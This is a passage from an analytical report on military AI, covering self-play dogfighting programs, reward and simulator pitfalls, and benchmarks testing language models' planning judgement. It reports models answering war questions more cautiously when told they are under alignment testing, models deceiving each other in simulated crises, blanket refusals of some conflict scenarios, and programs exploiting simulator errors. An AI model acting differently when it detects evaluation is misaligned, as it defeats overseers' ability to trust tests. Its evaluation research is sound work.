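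*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used self-play to train a simulated fighter pilot. The newest version of the program fought stored copies of earlier versions, mostly those of similar skill. When it won often enough, the laboratory stored a copy and began training the next version. The program's opponents therefore improved as it did, and the training needed no demonstrations from human pilots.

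This method works poorly early in training, because a program that can barely fly almost never gets an opponent in its sights and so has almost no rewards to learn from. Engineers can start it on easier tasks, or they can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to success.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) trained an air combat program for the arms company Lockheed Martin, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. With advice from fighter pilots, they rewarded a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not escape, and penalised flying too low or overshooting. They trained three policies with different rewards, plus a fourth that switched between them ten times a second. When they rewarded the switching policy only for its own hits and penalised it only for the opponent's, the program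 won 91 more fights than it lost out of 300. Two later versions, with extra penalties for flying low and for pointing away from the opponent, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The training fights also began from a different mix of positions, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it suggests that some of the experts' knowledge had re-entered the program through the reward.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

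DARPA held the trials to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight. Eight teams took part, and at the first event, in November 2019, their programs struggled just to fly the aircraft. In August 2020, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's instructor course. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

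Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron's program had trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, fighting 102 other programs. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He could change his tactics between fights, while the program could not learn during the event. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, after he took the fight down towards the minimum altitude.

The simulator helped the program considerably. It supplied the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor error, whereas Banger had to read the same fight through a virtual-reality headset. He was at least spared the physical strain of hard turns. There were no bullets either. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

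damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

Heron's program won largely by flying straight at its opponent and holding the cone on it more steadily. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take shots from nearly head-on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the program stayed within the F-16's physical limits but exploited the habits that such rules build into pilots. The rules exist to keep training safe, but a pilot who destroys an oncoming jet at very short range in war may still fly into the wreckage.

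Pope and colleagues also found that running the same program on a different type of graphics processor sometimes turned a won fight into a loss. The outputs differed by only about one part in a million, but the program made 50 control decisions a second, so the differences could build up.

The programs were better at aiming and fine control, as Banger said afterwards. The trials showed little about judgement, because the simulator removed most of the uncertainty that requires it. DARPA's Tim Grayson told Aviation Week that the agency chose dogfighting because it is "a closed-world problem", and that machines were still far from making the intuitive decisions needed to manage a battle.

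### From the simulator to the aircraft

AI agents first flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022, with safety pilots on board. In 2023, it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives no score. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

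In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent in a Gripen fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, where a pilot can detect the enemy only through sensors. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes eight X-62A flights in April 2026 without one of the simulator's biggest advantages. AI agents made 27 intercepts of airborne targets on these flights using data from a real infrared sensor.

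In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, one of a group that engineers had converted without changing the jet's core software. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the Air Force's first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, are in their largest evaluations so far.

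The AI can therefore control a real fighter well, but it is much less clear whether it can be relied on in a confused long-range battle. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the DARPA programme manager behind the July flights, said that "many hard questions remain" about this.

### Is it irresponsible not to use AI?

If machines can make some decisions better than officers, refusing to use them means accepting worse decisions. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) argue in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* that the ethical debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and the faults of machines, and has neglected human faults and the long planning that comes before anyone fires.

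The US Army divides its decision-making process into seven steps, from receiving a mission to issuing orders, and staffs do much of the work by hand. Analysts who work together drift towards agreement. Helicopter crews who receive an initial list of good positions may fail to look properly beyond it, an error called anchoring. Time pressure and large amounts of data make such errors more likely. Studying an enemy's whole system to find its most important parts normally takes months. Meerveld and colleagues think AI could help at every step, for example by analysing terrain or testing rival explanations of the same intelligence. They conclude that ignoring this potential could put soldiers and civilians at greater risk and would be "irresponsible and unethical".

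A commander who turns down a tool that would have revealed a school next to a target bears some responsibility for that choice, just as one who adopts a faulty tool does. But a duty to use such a tool depends on evidence that it improves decisions, and most of Meerveld and colleagues' examples show what AI might do or already produces, not whether it improved commanders' decisions. Commanders can also give too much weight to a machine's first suggestion.

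Their argument is also narrower than the title suggests. It concerns decision support under human control, and they accept that most people consider lethal autonomous weapons illegal and immoral. Wood and colleagues point out that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another. The same is true of arguments in favour, so a defender of autonomous fighters would need to argue for them separately.

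### Who decides what counts as winning

Reinforcement learning does not need examples from experts, but somebody still has to write the reward. Two of Lockheed Martin's three policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on, because their reward, unlike the third's, did not depend on which side they approached from. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour.

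A simple score for a dogfight might be

score = P(enemy destroyed) − w × P(own aircraft lost)

where w is the loss of one's own aircraft measured against the value of destroying the enemy's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head-on attack destroys the enemy 80% of the time and costs the aircraft 30% of the time, while a patient approach from behind gives 50% and 5%. If w is 1, the head-on attack scores 0.50 and the patient approach 0.45, so the program learns to attack head-on. If w is 3, the scores are −0.10 and 0.35, and it learns patience. The switch comes at w = 1.2.

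Running more simulated fights will not reveal the right value of w, because it depends on whether anyone is in the aircraft, how many other aircraft the force has, and what the force needs them for next week. Weighing these factors takes an experienced commander's judgement. The system therefore still relies on the judgement that engineers hoped to do without, since somebody has to choose w months before the fight.

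Even the discount factor γ involves such a choice. Lockheed Martin's team set it at 0.99, and the three policies that handled the controls acted 50 times a second, so they valued a reward ten seconds away at less than 1% of an immediate one. That may suit a gunfight, but the important results of a campaign may take years to appear, and people disagree about what they should be. A government may want to destroy an army, hold a town or keep an ally from leaving the war, and it may change its aim partway through.

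### Errors in the simulator

A program can also win by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find them. Suppose a thousand tactics are equally good, but the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with standard deviation σ. On average, the tactic that scores best will look about 3.2σ better than it is, compared with about 1.5σ if there were only ten tactics. A staff officer who sees a surprising plan at the top of the list can't tell from its score whether it is a real discovery like Move 37 or scored well because of an error in the simulator.

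Defenders of simulation reply that engineers can check it against live trials, as the X-62A programme does by testing software first in a digital environment and then in the aircraft. Where the results differ, engineers can correct the simulator and train the software again. They can also vary the simulated physics and add sensor errors during training, so that a tactic that depends on one exact setting no longer succeeds. This is a good answer for flying and sensing, where a test flight soon shows whether a prediction was right.

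But there have been few live trials. Even if all 27 of the April intercepts were independent and no attempt failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10% at the 95% confidence level. The opponents are also colleagues who follow safety rules and don't fire, so the trials test the simulation's model of the aircraft much better than its model of the enemy.

Even this limited check is mostly unavailable for campaign planning. Developers can compare a simulated war with real ones, but they have few to use and already know how those ended.

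## Do systems trained on doctrine show judgement when tested?

Developers can't check a planning system against many real wars, but they can give it test questions. People who train systems on doctrine expect them to apply it sensibly to new cases, while critics expect them only to repeat it. Doctrine usually gives good advice, so a system that only repeats it will answer most questions the same way as one that can judge when to apply it. Their answers would match on nearly all of SALUTE's test, because the correct answers were in the source documents.

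Plans are also harder to mark than repaired computer programs, which either work or don't. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a military plan has no such simple measure, because it must balance the mission against the risk to the force while the intelligence keeps changing.

Most of the models researchers have examined are general ones without SALUTE's extra military training. Like GPT-5, they probably saw public doctrine in pretraining, so the question of whether a model is recalling doctrine or exercising judgement applies to them too.

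### Planning from incomplete documents

MA-Bench, published in October 2026, covers mission analysis, the first step of US joint planning in which a staff reaches its own conclusions. The staff reads its orders, the intelligence and the list of available forces, and states the problem before anyone proposes a course of action.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the American company Scale AI, give the model ten to twelve documents for each of the ten invented crises. The documents follow the format of real staff papers and include unconfirmed reports and figures that don't match. In one crisis, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians and told planners to prepare for regime change but not to start it yet. The model must write a brief of at most 3,000 words covering twelve topics. Its instructions list the topics, so the task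 doesn't require it to recall what a brief should contain under doctrine.

The experts' 1,257 marking criteria fall into three groups. A brief can meet 400 of them by repeating something that one document states, such as the no-fly zone. Another 406 require it to combine several facts. The remaining 451 require a judgement that no document states. For Cuba, one of these is that protecting civilians conflicts with planning regime change, and that the staff must keep the two visibly separate.

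Meeting a criterion earns 9 points if it is critically important, 5 if important and 2 if slightly important, and each listed mistake costs 5 or 9 points. The score is

S = (points earned − points lost through mistakes) / (points available)

A perfect brief scores 1, and one that meets no criteria and makes no listed mistakes scores 0. The formula contains no veto, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the score as "veto-carrying". A critical mistake subtracts 9 points, and an average crisis has about 720 available, so the score falls by only about 0.01. A brief could treat moderate-confidence intelligence about Iranian proxies as confirmed fact and its score would barely change. The researchers also publish the number of mistakes separately, and a commander should probably look at that first.

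They tested twenty models:

| Model | Maker | Weighted score | Criteria right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 0.574 | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 0.540 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.514 | 56 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 0.505 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0.485 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.428 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.370 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.340 | 41 |
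| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.302 | 38 |

The other eleven models scored between 0.31 and 0.48. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so small gaps mean little. Fable 5.1 would have scored 0.510 if a content filter had not cut off nine of its fifty briefs. Meta, which makes the top model, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, but AI judges from OpenAI and Google each marked every brief, and both ranked Meta's model first.

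Every model met more of the stated criteria (58% overall) than the inferred ones (33%). Criteria that required combining several facts fell in between (49%). Models did best on constraints (72%), which the documents mostly spell out, and worst on working out what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%). In one brief on Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although it had all the facts it needed.

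This is the best public evidence that models find facts more easily than they work out what follows from them. But it is hard to say how bad 33% is, because no human planner wrote a brief for comparison, and each brief would take a planning team a week or more. Human planners limited to 3,000 words would also leave things out, and omission is the models' main failing. At least 60% of the missed criteria were absent from the brief, while under 2% involved a wrong or unsupported statement. Since models also missed 42% of the facts stated outright, some of their trouble with inferred points may come from the same tendency to omit things.

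When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the word limit, the average score rose by about 0.10 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.699. Some of the earlier omissions were evidently due to the limit rather than to missing knowledge. The limit only partly excuses them, because a commander who asks for a short brief relies on the staff to judge what to include.

Giving a model more time to reason changed its score by at most 0.08 and did not always raise it. But newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, so the low scores are not a fixed limit.

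### Tactical decisions from past wars

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on lower-level decisions. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. Each model played the commander and wrote a course of action. Three AI judges marked it out of ten, with up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The researchers averaged the marks and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

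The results for the best closed model, the best open one and the weakest small one were:

| Scenarios (number) | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground or desert (18) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Mountains or forest (58) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Urban (28) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| War between states (19) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Insurgency (50) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
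| Hybrid or "grey zone" conflict (12) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Forces within 2 to 1 (32) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Forces beyond 3 to 1 (71) | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

All nine models did worse in towns, in irregular wars and when the two sides were very unequal. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on a lot of text about conventional wars between states, and then applied the patterns of those wars to fights against enemies without uniforms. If so, this is the kind of failure of judgement that critics predict.

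The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Insurgencies are also harder for people, and no officers attempted the scenarios, so there are no human scores for comparison. The researchers attribute part of the drop in urban scores to civilians and protected buildings, yet models did almost as badly in mountains and forests, where there are usually fewer of both. The three effects may also overlap, since a fight in a town is often against insurgents and between unequal forces, and the published scores are broken down by only one factor at a time.

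Another part of WARBENCH comes closer to testing judgement by deleting some sentences from each scenario or replacing facts with conflicting reports. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. It fell to 0.48 when 40% of the facts were in conflict. When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one and ignore the other. When information on terrain and civilians was missing, they often compared only troop numbers, whereas a careful officer would have pointed out the gap and asked about it. Some of the drop has nothing to do with judgement, because nobody can choose the right target if the sentence describing it has been deleted.

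Five of the models could also reason at length before answering. Doing so raised their compliance with the laws of war by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but their tactical scores by only 0.02. It seems mostly to have helped them recall rules they had already learned.

Refusals were not a sign of good judgement either. The closed models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the similarly violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

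The small models did badly throughout, averaging between 0.17 and 0.22. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to run on less memory cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%, which is a concern for anyone who wants to run a model on a soldier's device without a network. But these models had no military training, and all three are much smaller than EdgeRunner's.

### Abandoning doctrine when outnumbered

Li and colleagues report that, when forces are extremely unequal, models "frequently abandon structured military doctrine". Some withdrew too early, and others attacked when they were too heavily outnumbered to win. The researchers treat both as a breakdown in reasoning.

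A good commander might also withdraw from a stronger enemy or depart boldly from doctrine. Withdrawal is within doctrine, and army manuals explain how to do it. In 1812, the Russian commander Mikhail Kutuzov gave up Moscow instead of fighting for it again, and kept his army. At Chancellorsville in 1863, Robert E. Lee was outnumbered about two to one and won after dividing his army, against the standard advice to concentrate it. But George Custer also divided his force, at the Little Bighorn in 1876, and died with every man in the part he led.

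To tell whether a model judged well when it departed from doctrine, we need to know whether it knew the usual rule, had a reason to think the rule didn't apply, and was right about the facts behind that reason. Li and colleagues don't say how often models abandoned doctrine or what counted as a premature withdrawal. They also don't report separate results for the scenarios in which the model commanded the weaker side.

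The marking scheme may itself discourage retreat. Six of the ten points are for choosing targets and allocating forces, and only two are for keeping one's own troops alive. Unless a scenario's checklist allows for withdrawal, a sensible withdrawal could get no points for targets and full marks for everything else. It would then score 0.7, which is below Claude Opus 4.6's average in the most unequal scenarios.

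One plan that the researchers print in full shows both problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 commanded about 400 exhausted troops against 1,500 rebels, some of them children, in a city with a crowded hospital next to the rebel position. It proposed tricking the rebels into expecting a helicopter attack during a dust storm that, by its own assessment, would ground the helicopters. It also ordered troops to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, some of which it assumed were parked beside the hospital. These are real failures because the plan contradicts facts available to the model.

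But Li and colleagues also criticise the plan for telling soldiers not to fire at armed people until they commit a hostile act. They think this rule would paralyse tired troops in a dust storm. Some experienced officers would agree, but others would call the rule the best part of the plan.

### People and models in the same wargame

Wargames let researchers compare models with people directly. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known comparison, which involved 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two moves. Before the second move, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of players in the same game.

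GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The weakest model therefore matched the experts most closely, which is a good reason not to treat resemblance as skill. The designers deliberately made a game with no best answer, so the results couldn't show who played better.

The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to reach agreement through discussion, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did.

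Lamparth and colleagues found mixed results, which later writers have sometimes simplified. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises them as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but all three models also chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

All three models are now old, so we can probably learn little about current ones from the flat discussions. In Payne's own simulated nuclear crises, recent models playing opposing leaders deceived each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. Nobody seems to have repeated the Taiwan game with recent models.

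The closest study to a replication uses different games and less experienced people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second, after events had moved on. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

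That might mean the models adapted badly, or that the students did. Solopova and colleagues measured agreement, not quality, so they can't tell which. Their more useful finding is that the models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, with little about how an opponent might exploit them.

### What officers thought of the answers

Officers have given models better marks when questioning them in person. The U.S. Army War College (2026) had panels of its staff give its oral final exam to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. No examiner failed any of them. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, students need at least a B in each of three parts: combining ideas from the course, strategic thinking and communication.

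This is a real achievement, since most students at the college are lieutenant colonels or colonels, and an examiner can press a candidate who gives a rehearsed answer. It is also compatible with the low scores on MA-Bench, where models mostly failed by leaving things out. An examiner who asks about a missing point has already identified it for the candidate, which a planning staff would have to do for itself.

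Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, built a simpler system and tested it in a small Brazilian trial. The assistant uses retrieval to answer pilots' questions from manuals without a network connection. Using each of three small open models, it answered five questions about one chapter of a published air combat manual. Three fighter pilots, with an average of 933 flying hours, rated the 15 answers. The models' average ratings were 4.00, 4.13 and 4.40 out of five, and all three pilots gave full marks for speed compared with searching the manual by hand.

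One question was about the weaknesses of an older doctrine called Fighting Wing, and every pilot gave every model's answer a 3. Dantas suggests that the models may not have been given the relevant passages. This is probably right, because all three models received the same retrieved passages and are unlikely to have failed in exactly the same way independently. The scores therefore don't show that models can repeat a doctrine but not criticise it. The software found five passages but passed on only about three of them in full.

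The assistant had instructions to answer strictly from the chapter, so the pilots were rating how it found and relayed information, which it did well. None of them used it to make a decision. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably write better answers, but they would still need the right passages.

### Who marks the answers

Wargame designers have argued for two centuries about how to judge play. In the 1820s, Prussian officers used tables and dice to decide the results of moves. By the 1870s, many umpires found these rules too slow and relied on their own judgement instead, which brought in their biases. AI judges can bring in biases too.

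In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the method of judging matters. In his exercise, a player proposes an action and claims some chance of success, an adjudicator sets the number needed to succeed, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. He had Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rule on 378 actions from nine games, keeping the die rolls fixed. He then ran the same judges again.

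A second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when a rule suggested the number and the judge could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when the judge chose the number freely. Replacing one company's judge with the other's added only about three percentage points to this, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. How much freedom the judge has therefore seems to matter more than which company's judge is used.

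Totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules alone had produced, but successes rose by only 8 because the reversals mostly cancelled out. Conclusions that depended on a few rulings were fragile. One that depended on 15 rulings changed in every repeat run, while one that depended on 190 changed only once, in a single game. The judges' responses also gave little warning of reversals. No panel member reported being unsure in any of the 1,511 rulings, and cases with wide disagreement were no more likely to be reversed.

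Epstein's exercise concerned an AI security incident and measured consistency rather than correctness, but its results still help in interpreting the military tests. MA-Bench's judge has little discretion because it marks one narrow criterion at a time as met or not met. The 33% for inferred judgements combines more than 22,000 such verdicts, so noise in the marking is unlikely to explain it. MA-Bench's use of only ten crises is a bigger weakness. WARBENCH's score for hybrid conflict is based on twelve scenarios, and its claim about abandoning doctrine is based on an unknown number.

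A consistent judge may still be wrong, so the best check is to compare it with people. On the sample that four planners marked for MA-Bench, the AI judge agreed with their majority 78% of the time, which is respectable given how often the planners disagreed with one another. But agreement was poor on critical mistakes, which the judge found in 45% of cases and the planners in 9%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this to confusing forms, on which a "pass" meant the brief had made the mistake, and they corrected 13 criteria before the main marking. The reported average of about four mistakes per brief is still much less certain than the other results.

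In WARBENCH, specialists in military law wrote the checklists, including those for tactics. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI judges using the checklists matched human experts' legal verdicts 89% of the time, compared with 71% without them. Li and colleagues report no similar check of the tactical marks. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, and they came first, second and fourth. They are strong models and may have earned those places, but it would have been better to use judges that weren't being tested. On MA-Bench, the researchers checked for favouritism by the judges and found almost none.

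### A test that separates recall from judgement

A decisive test would need cases in which following doctrine is wrong and nearly identical cases in which following it is right. Without the second kind, a system could score well by always departing from doctrine.

SALUTE's artillery question, about delaying a survey while satellite positioning works, could be adapted into three hypothetical versions. In the first, nothing unusual is happening, and waiting is right. In the second, the intelligence summary mentions that an enemy jamming unit moved into range overnight, so the battery should survey now. In the third, the summary mentions a jamming unit that is too far away to matter, so waiting is right again. The system sees only one version at a time, and nothing in the documents connects jammers with surveying.

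A system that always follows doctrine would fail every set, because it would get the overnight jammer wrong. Suppose instead that a system ignores the facts and departs from doctrine with probability p. It gets a whole set right with probability

p(1 − p)²

which is never more than 4/27, or about 15%. A system that panics whenever it reads the word "jamming" would fail on the distant unit. Over a hundred or so different sets, a score well above 15% would be hard to explain without some grasp of when the rule applies.

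A test of judgement would have to use cases that the models had not seen in training. MA-Bench's documents and criteria were unpublished before the test, but anyone can now download them, so future models may train on them. Li and colleagues used real wars and removed scenarios that models seemed to recognise, but they could run their stricter check for memorised text only on open models.

Officers should take the test before any system does. Lieutenants who have just passed the course and officers with fifteen years' experience have studied much the same doctrine, so the most useful cases are those that the experienced officers get right and the lieutenants get wrong. The documents should include any facts that only experienced officers would know, such as how long a survey takes. A system that then scored like the lieutenants would have learned the doctrine, while one that scored like the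 experienced officers would have learned some of what the course leaves out. Where experienced officers disagree, as medics did about priorities in the triage trial, the case has no right answer and should be dropped.

The US military is starting to collect more results from human players. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes planned wargames in which Marines and other service members will face an AI-controlled enemy. Winning would show skill at the game, but the organisers could learn more about judgement by changing the situation partway through so that the standard response stops working.

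The system also shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before he added the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models afterward. Real orders don't come with such a sentence, so testers should run the same cases with and without signs of a test and compare the answers.

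Experienced officers should mark the plans without knowing which ones a machine wrote. They should mark the decision separately from the explanation, since a fluent explanation can make a poor decision look better, and some good officers explain themselves badly.

Even with better marking, written cases are also limited because their writers have already done much of the noticing. If a case about the lieutenant's checkpoint says that the tea seller is still pouring tea, the system only has to work out why that matters, whereas she had to pick him out from everything else on the road. A harder test would use several hours of video and radio traffic from an exercise, without indicating which thirty seconds were important.

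## What risk assessments can teach a system

An officer fills in a risk assessment before the operation happens, so the form records a real prediction, unlike a test case, whose writer usually knows the answer already. If somebody later records how the operation went, a developer has both a question and its answer. Armies routinely fill in these forms for road marches as well as air missions, so they look like good material for teaching a system to judge danger.

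### From hazard to signature

The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) sets out the standard risk matrix, which turns separate estimates of a hazard's likelihood and severity into a level of risk:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
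| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Next, the officer lists controls, the measures against each hazard, and reads the matrix again to find the residual risk. The lieutenant at the checkpoint had rated a vehicle attack as unlikely but catastrophic, which is a medium risk. She had rated civilians misunderstanding signals as occasional and critical, which is a high risk. After planning signs and an interpreter, she could rate a misunderstanding as "seldom", which lowered the risk to medium. The risk level for a whole operation must be at least as high as that of its worst remaining hazard, and a commander may set it higher if several small hazards could combine.

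The Army lets commanders set local policy on who may accept each level of risk. Under the rules printed on Cadet Command's *Risk Management Worksheet* (2001), used for training student officers, a battalion commander could normally accept only a low risk. A moderate risk went to the brigade commander, and a high risk to the commanding general or the deputy. The lieutenant's battalion commander could not have signed her form under those rules, so a system would need each command's policy to interpret the signatures.

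The levels are also broad. "Catastrophic" covers both the death of one soldier and the complete failure of a mission. The Army gives rough numbers for only two of the five likelihoods. It expects a "frequent" event within about 500 exposures to the hazard and a "likely" one within about 1,000, which isn't enough to turn "occasional" into a percentage. *The Trouble with Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) calls the theory behind such grids superficial and argues that experts would be more useful helping to build quantitative models. The Army partly agrees, since it tells soldiers that experience outweighs "any set of alphanumeric codes". That is sensible advice for an officer, but a system trained on the forms has only the codes to learn from.

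### What the form leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2014) has columns for each hazard, its initial risk level, the control, who will carry it out and how, and the residual risk level. It also has spaces for the overall risk level, a supervision plan, a recommended course of action, and approval or disapproval. Likelihood and severity have no separate columns, so an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both appear as "medium". The form has no box for the reasons behind a rating, the options the officer rejected, or what the mission would gain. A commander can explain a decision under "additional guidance" but doesn't have to.

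Suppose the lieutenant had considered moving the checkpoint so that drivers would not face the evening sun, but decided against it because the only other site had no cover. A system could learn a lot from that comparison, but the form contains only the plan she kept. Her decision not to fire the flare isn't on any form. The U.S. Army calls this kind of decision real-time risk management, and accepts that soldiers may have time only for a quick mental or verbal assessment. The paperwork therefore mostly covers decisions that people had time to think about.

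Officers also have a reason to understate risk. If a battalion commander can accept a medium risk but must send a high one to brigade, a busy staff will want to rate the risk medium. Staff are supposed to add controls until the level falls, but the entry for an interpreter looks the same whether or not one will be there. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, found untruthfulness "surprisingly common" in the US military and thought the institution encouraged much of it. They were writing about the profession in general, so their finding doesn't show how many risk forms understate the risk. A developer could check for this by comparing commands with different rules about who can accept each level of risk. If ratings cluster just below each command's threshold, the threshold is probably influencing them.

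Some officers doubt that the process works even without such pressure. Major Courtney Zimmerman, who heads instruction at the Army's chemical defence school, complained in Fort Leonard Wood's *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken* (December 2024) that leaders seldom specifically address the risk to the force or to the mission during planning, and described the choice of red, amber or green as subjective. This is one officer's opinion, without data, but some researchers in other fields have measured how subjective such ratings are.

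### How well raters agree

Public tests of how consistently army officers fill in the matrix are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, which describes two studies at a large European airline. In one, ten accident investigators assessed the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level for 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. In the other, software weighted the judgement of 14 experienced pilots, and only four proved reliable enough to use as experts. Airlines keep careful accident records, so platoon leaders are unlikely to do much better.

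More precise figures come from a more distant field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. It was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. Averaging the ratings of several people helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

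kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three raters, reliability would be about 0.37 for likelihood and 0.41 for severity, which is still poor. Reaching 0.8 for likelihood would take 21 raters, which is too many officers for an army to assign to one form.

Even 21 raters might not solve the problem, because the experts disagreed systematically, based on different clinical principles that averaging can't reconcile. The Army's matrix allows the same kind of disagreement. It classes "unacceptable" collateral damage as catastrophic and "significant" collateral damage as only critical, so two officers can agree on exactly what would happen to a village and still choose different rows.

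Checking old ratings against results would help more. The Army tells units to keep the form with their review after an operation, and to ask whether the residual risk levels were right. But the GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in April 2023 that National Guard helicopter units did not continuously update their risk worksheets with accident data. *Watchdog warns Guard pilots not getting enough hours to fly safely* (Winkie, 2023) reports that the auditors also pointed to risk documents that were not standardised. Before pooling such forms, a developer would have to find out whether "medium" meant the same thing in each unit.

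### Missions that never flew

Even a unit that recorded every result would have none for the missions it cancelled. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, where earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending and hiring. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a firm learns how well someone works only if it hires them.

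In an invented case, officers rate 200 helicopter missions as high-risk, and 30 would fail if all 200 flew. The commander cancels 150 for reasons not recorded on the risk assessment form. Two of the 50 missions that fly end in failure.

| Missions | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Cancelled | 150 | 28, which nobody ever sees | 19% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% |

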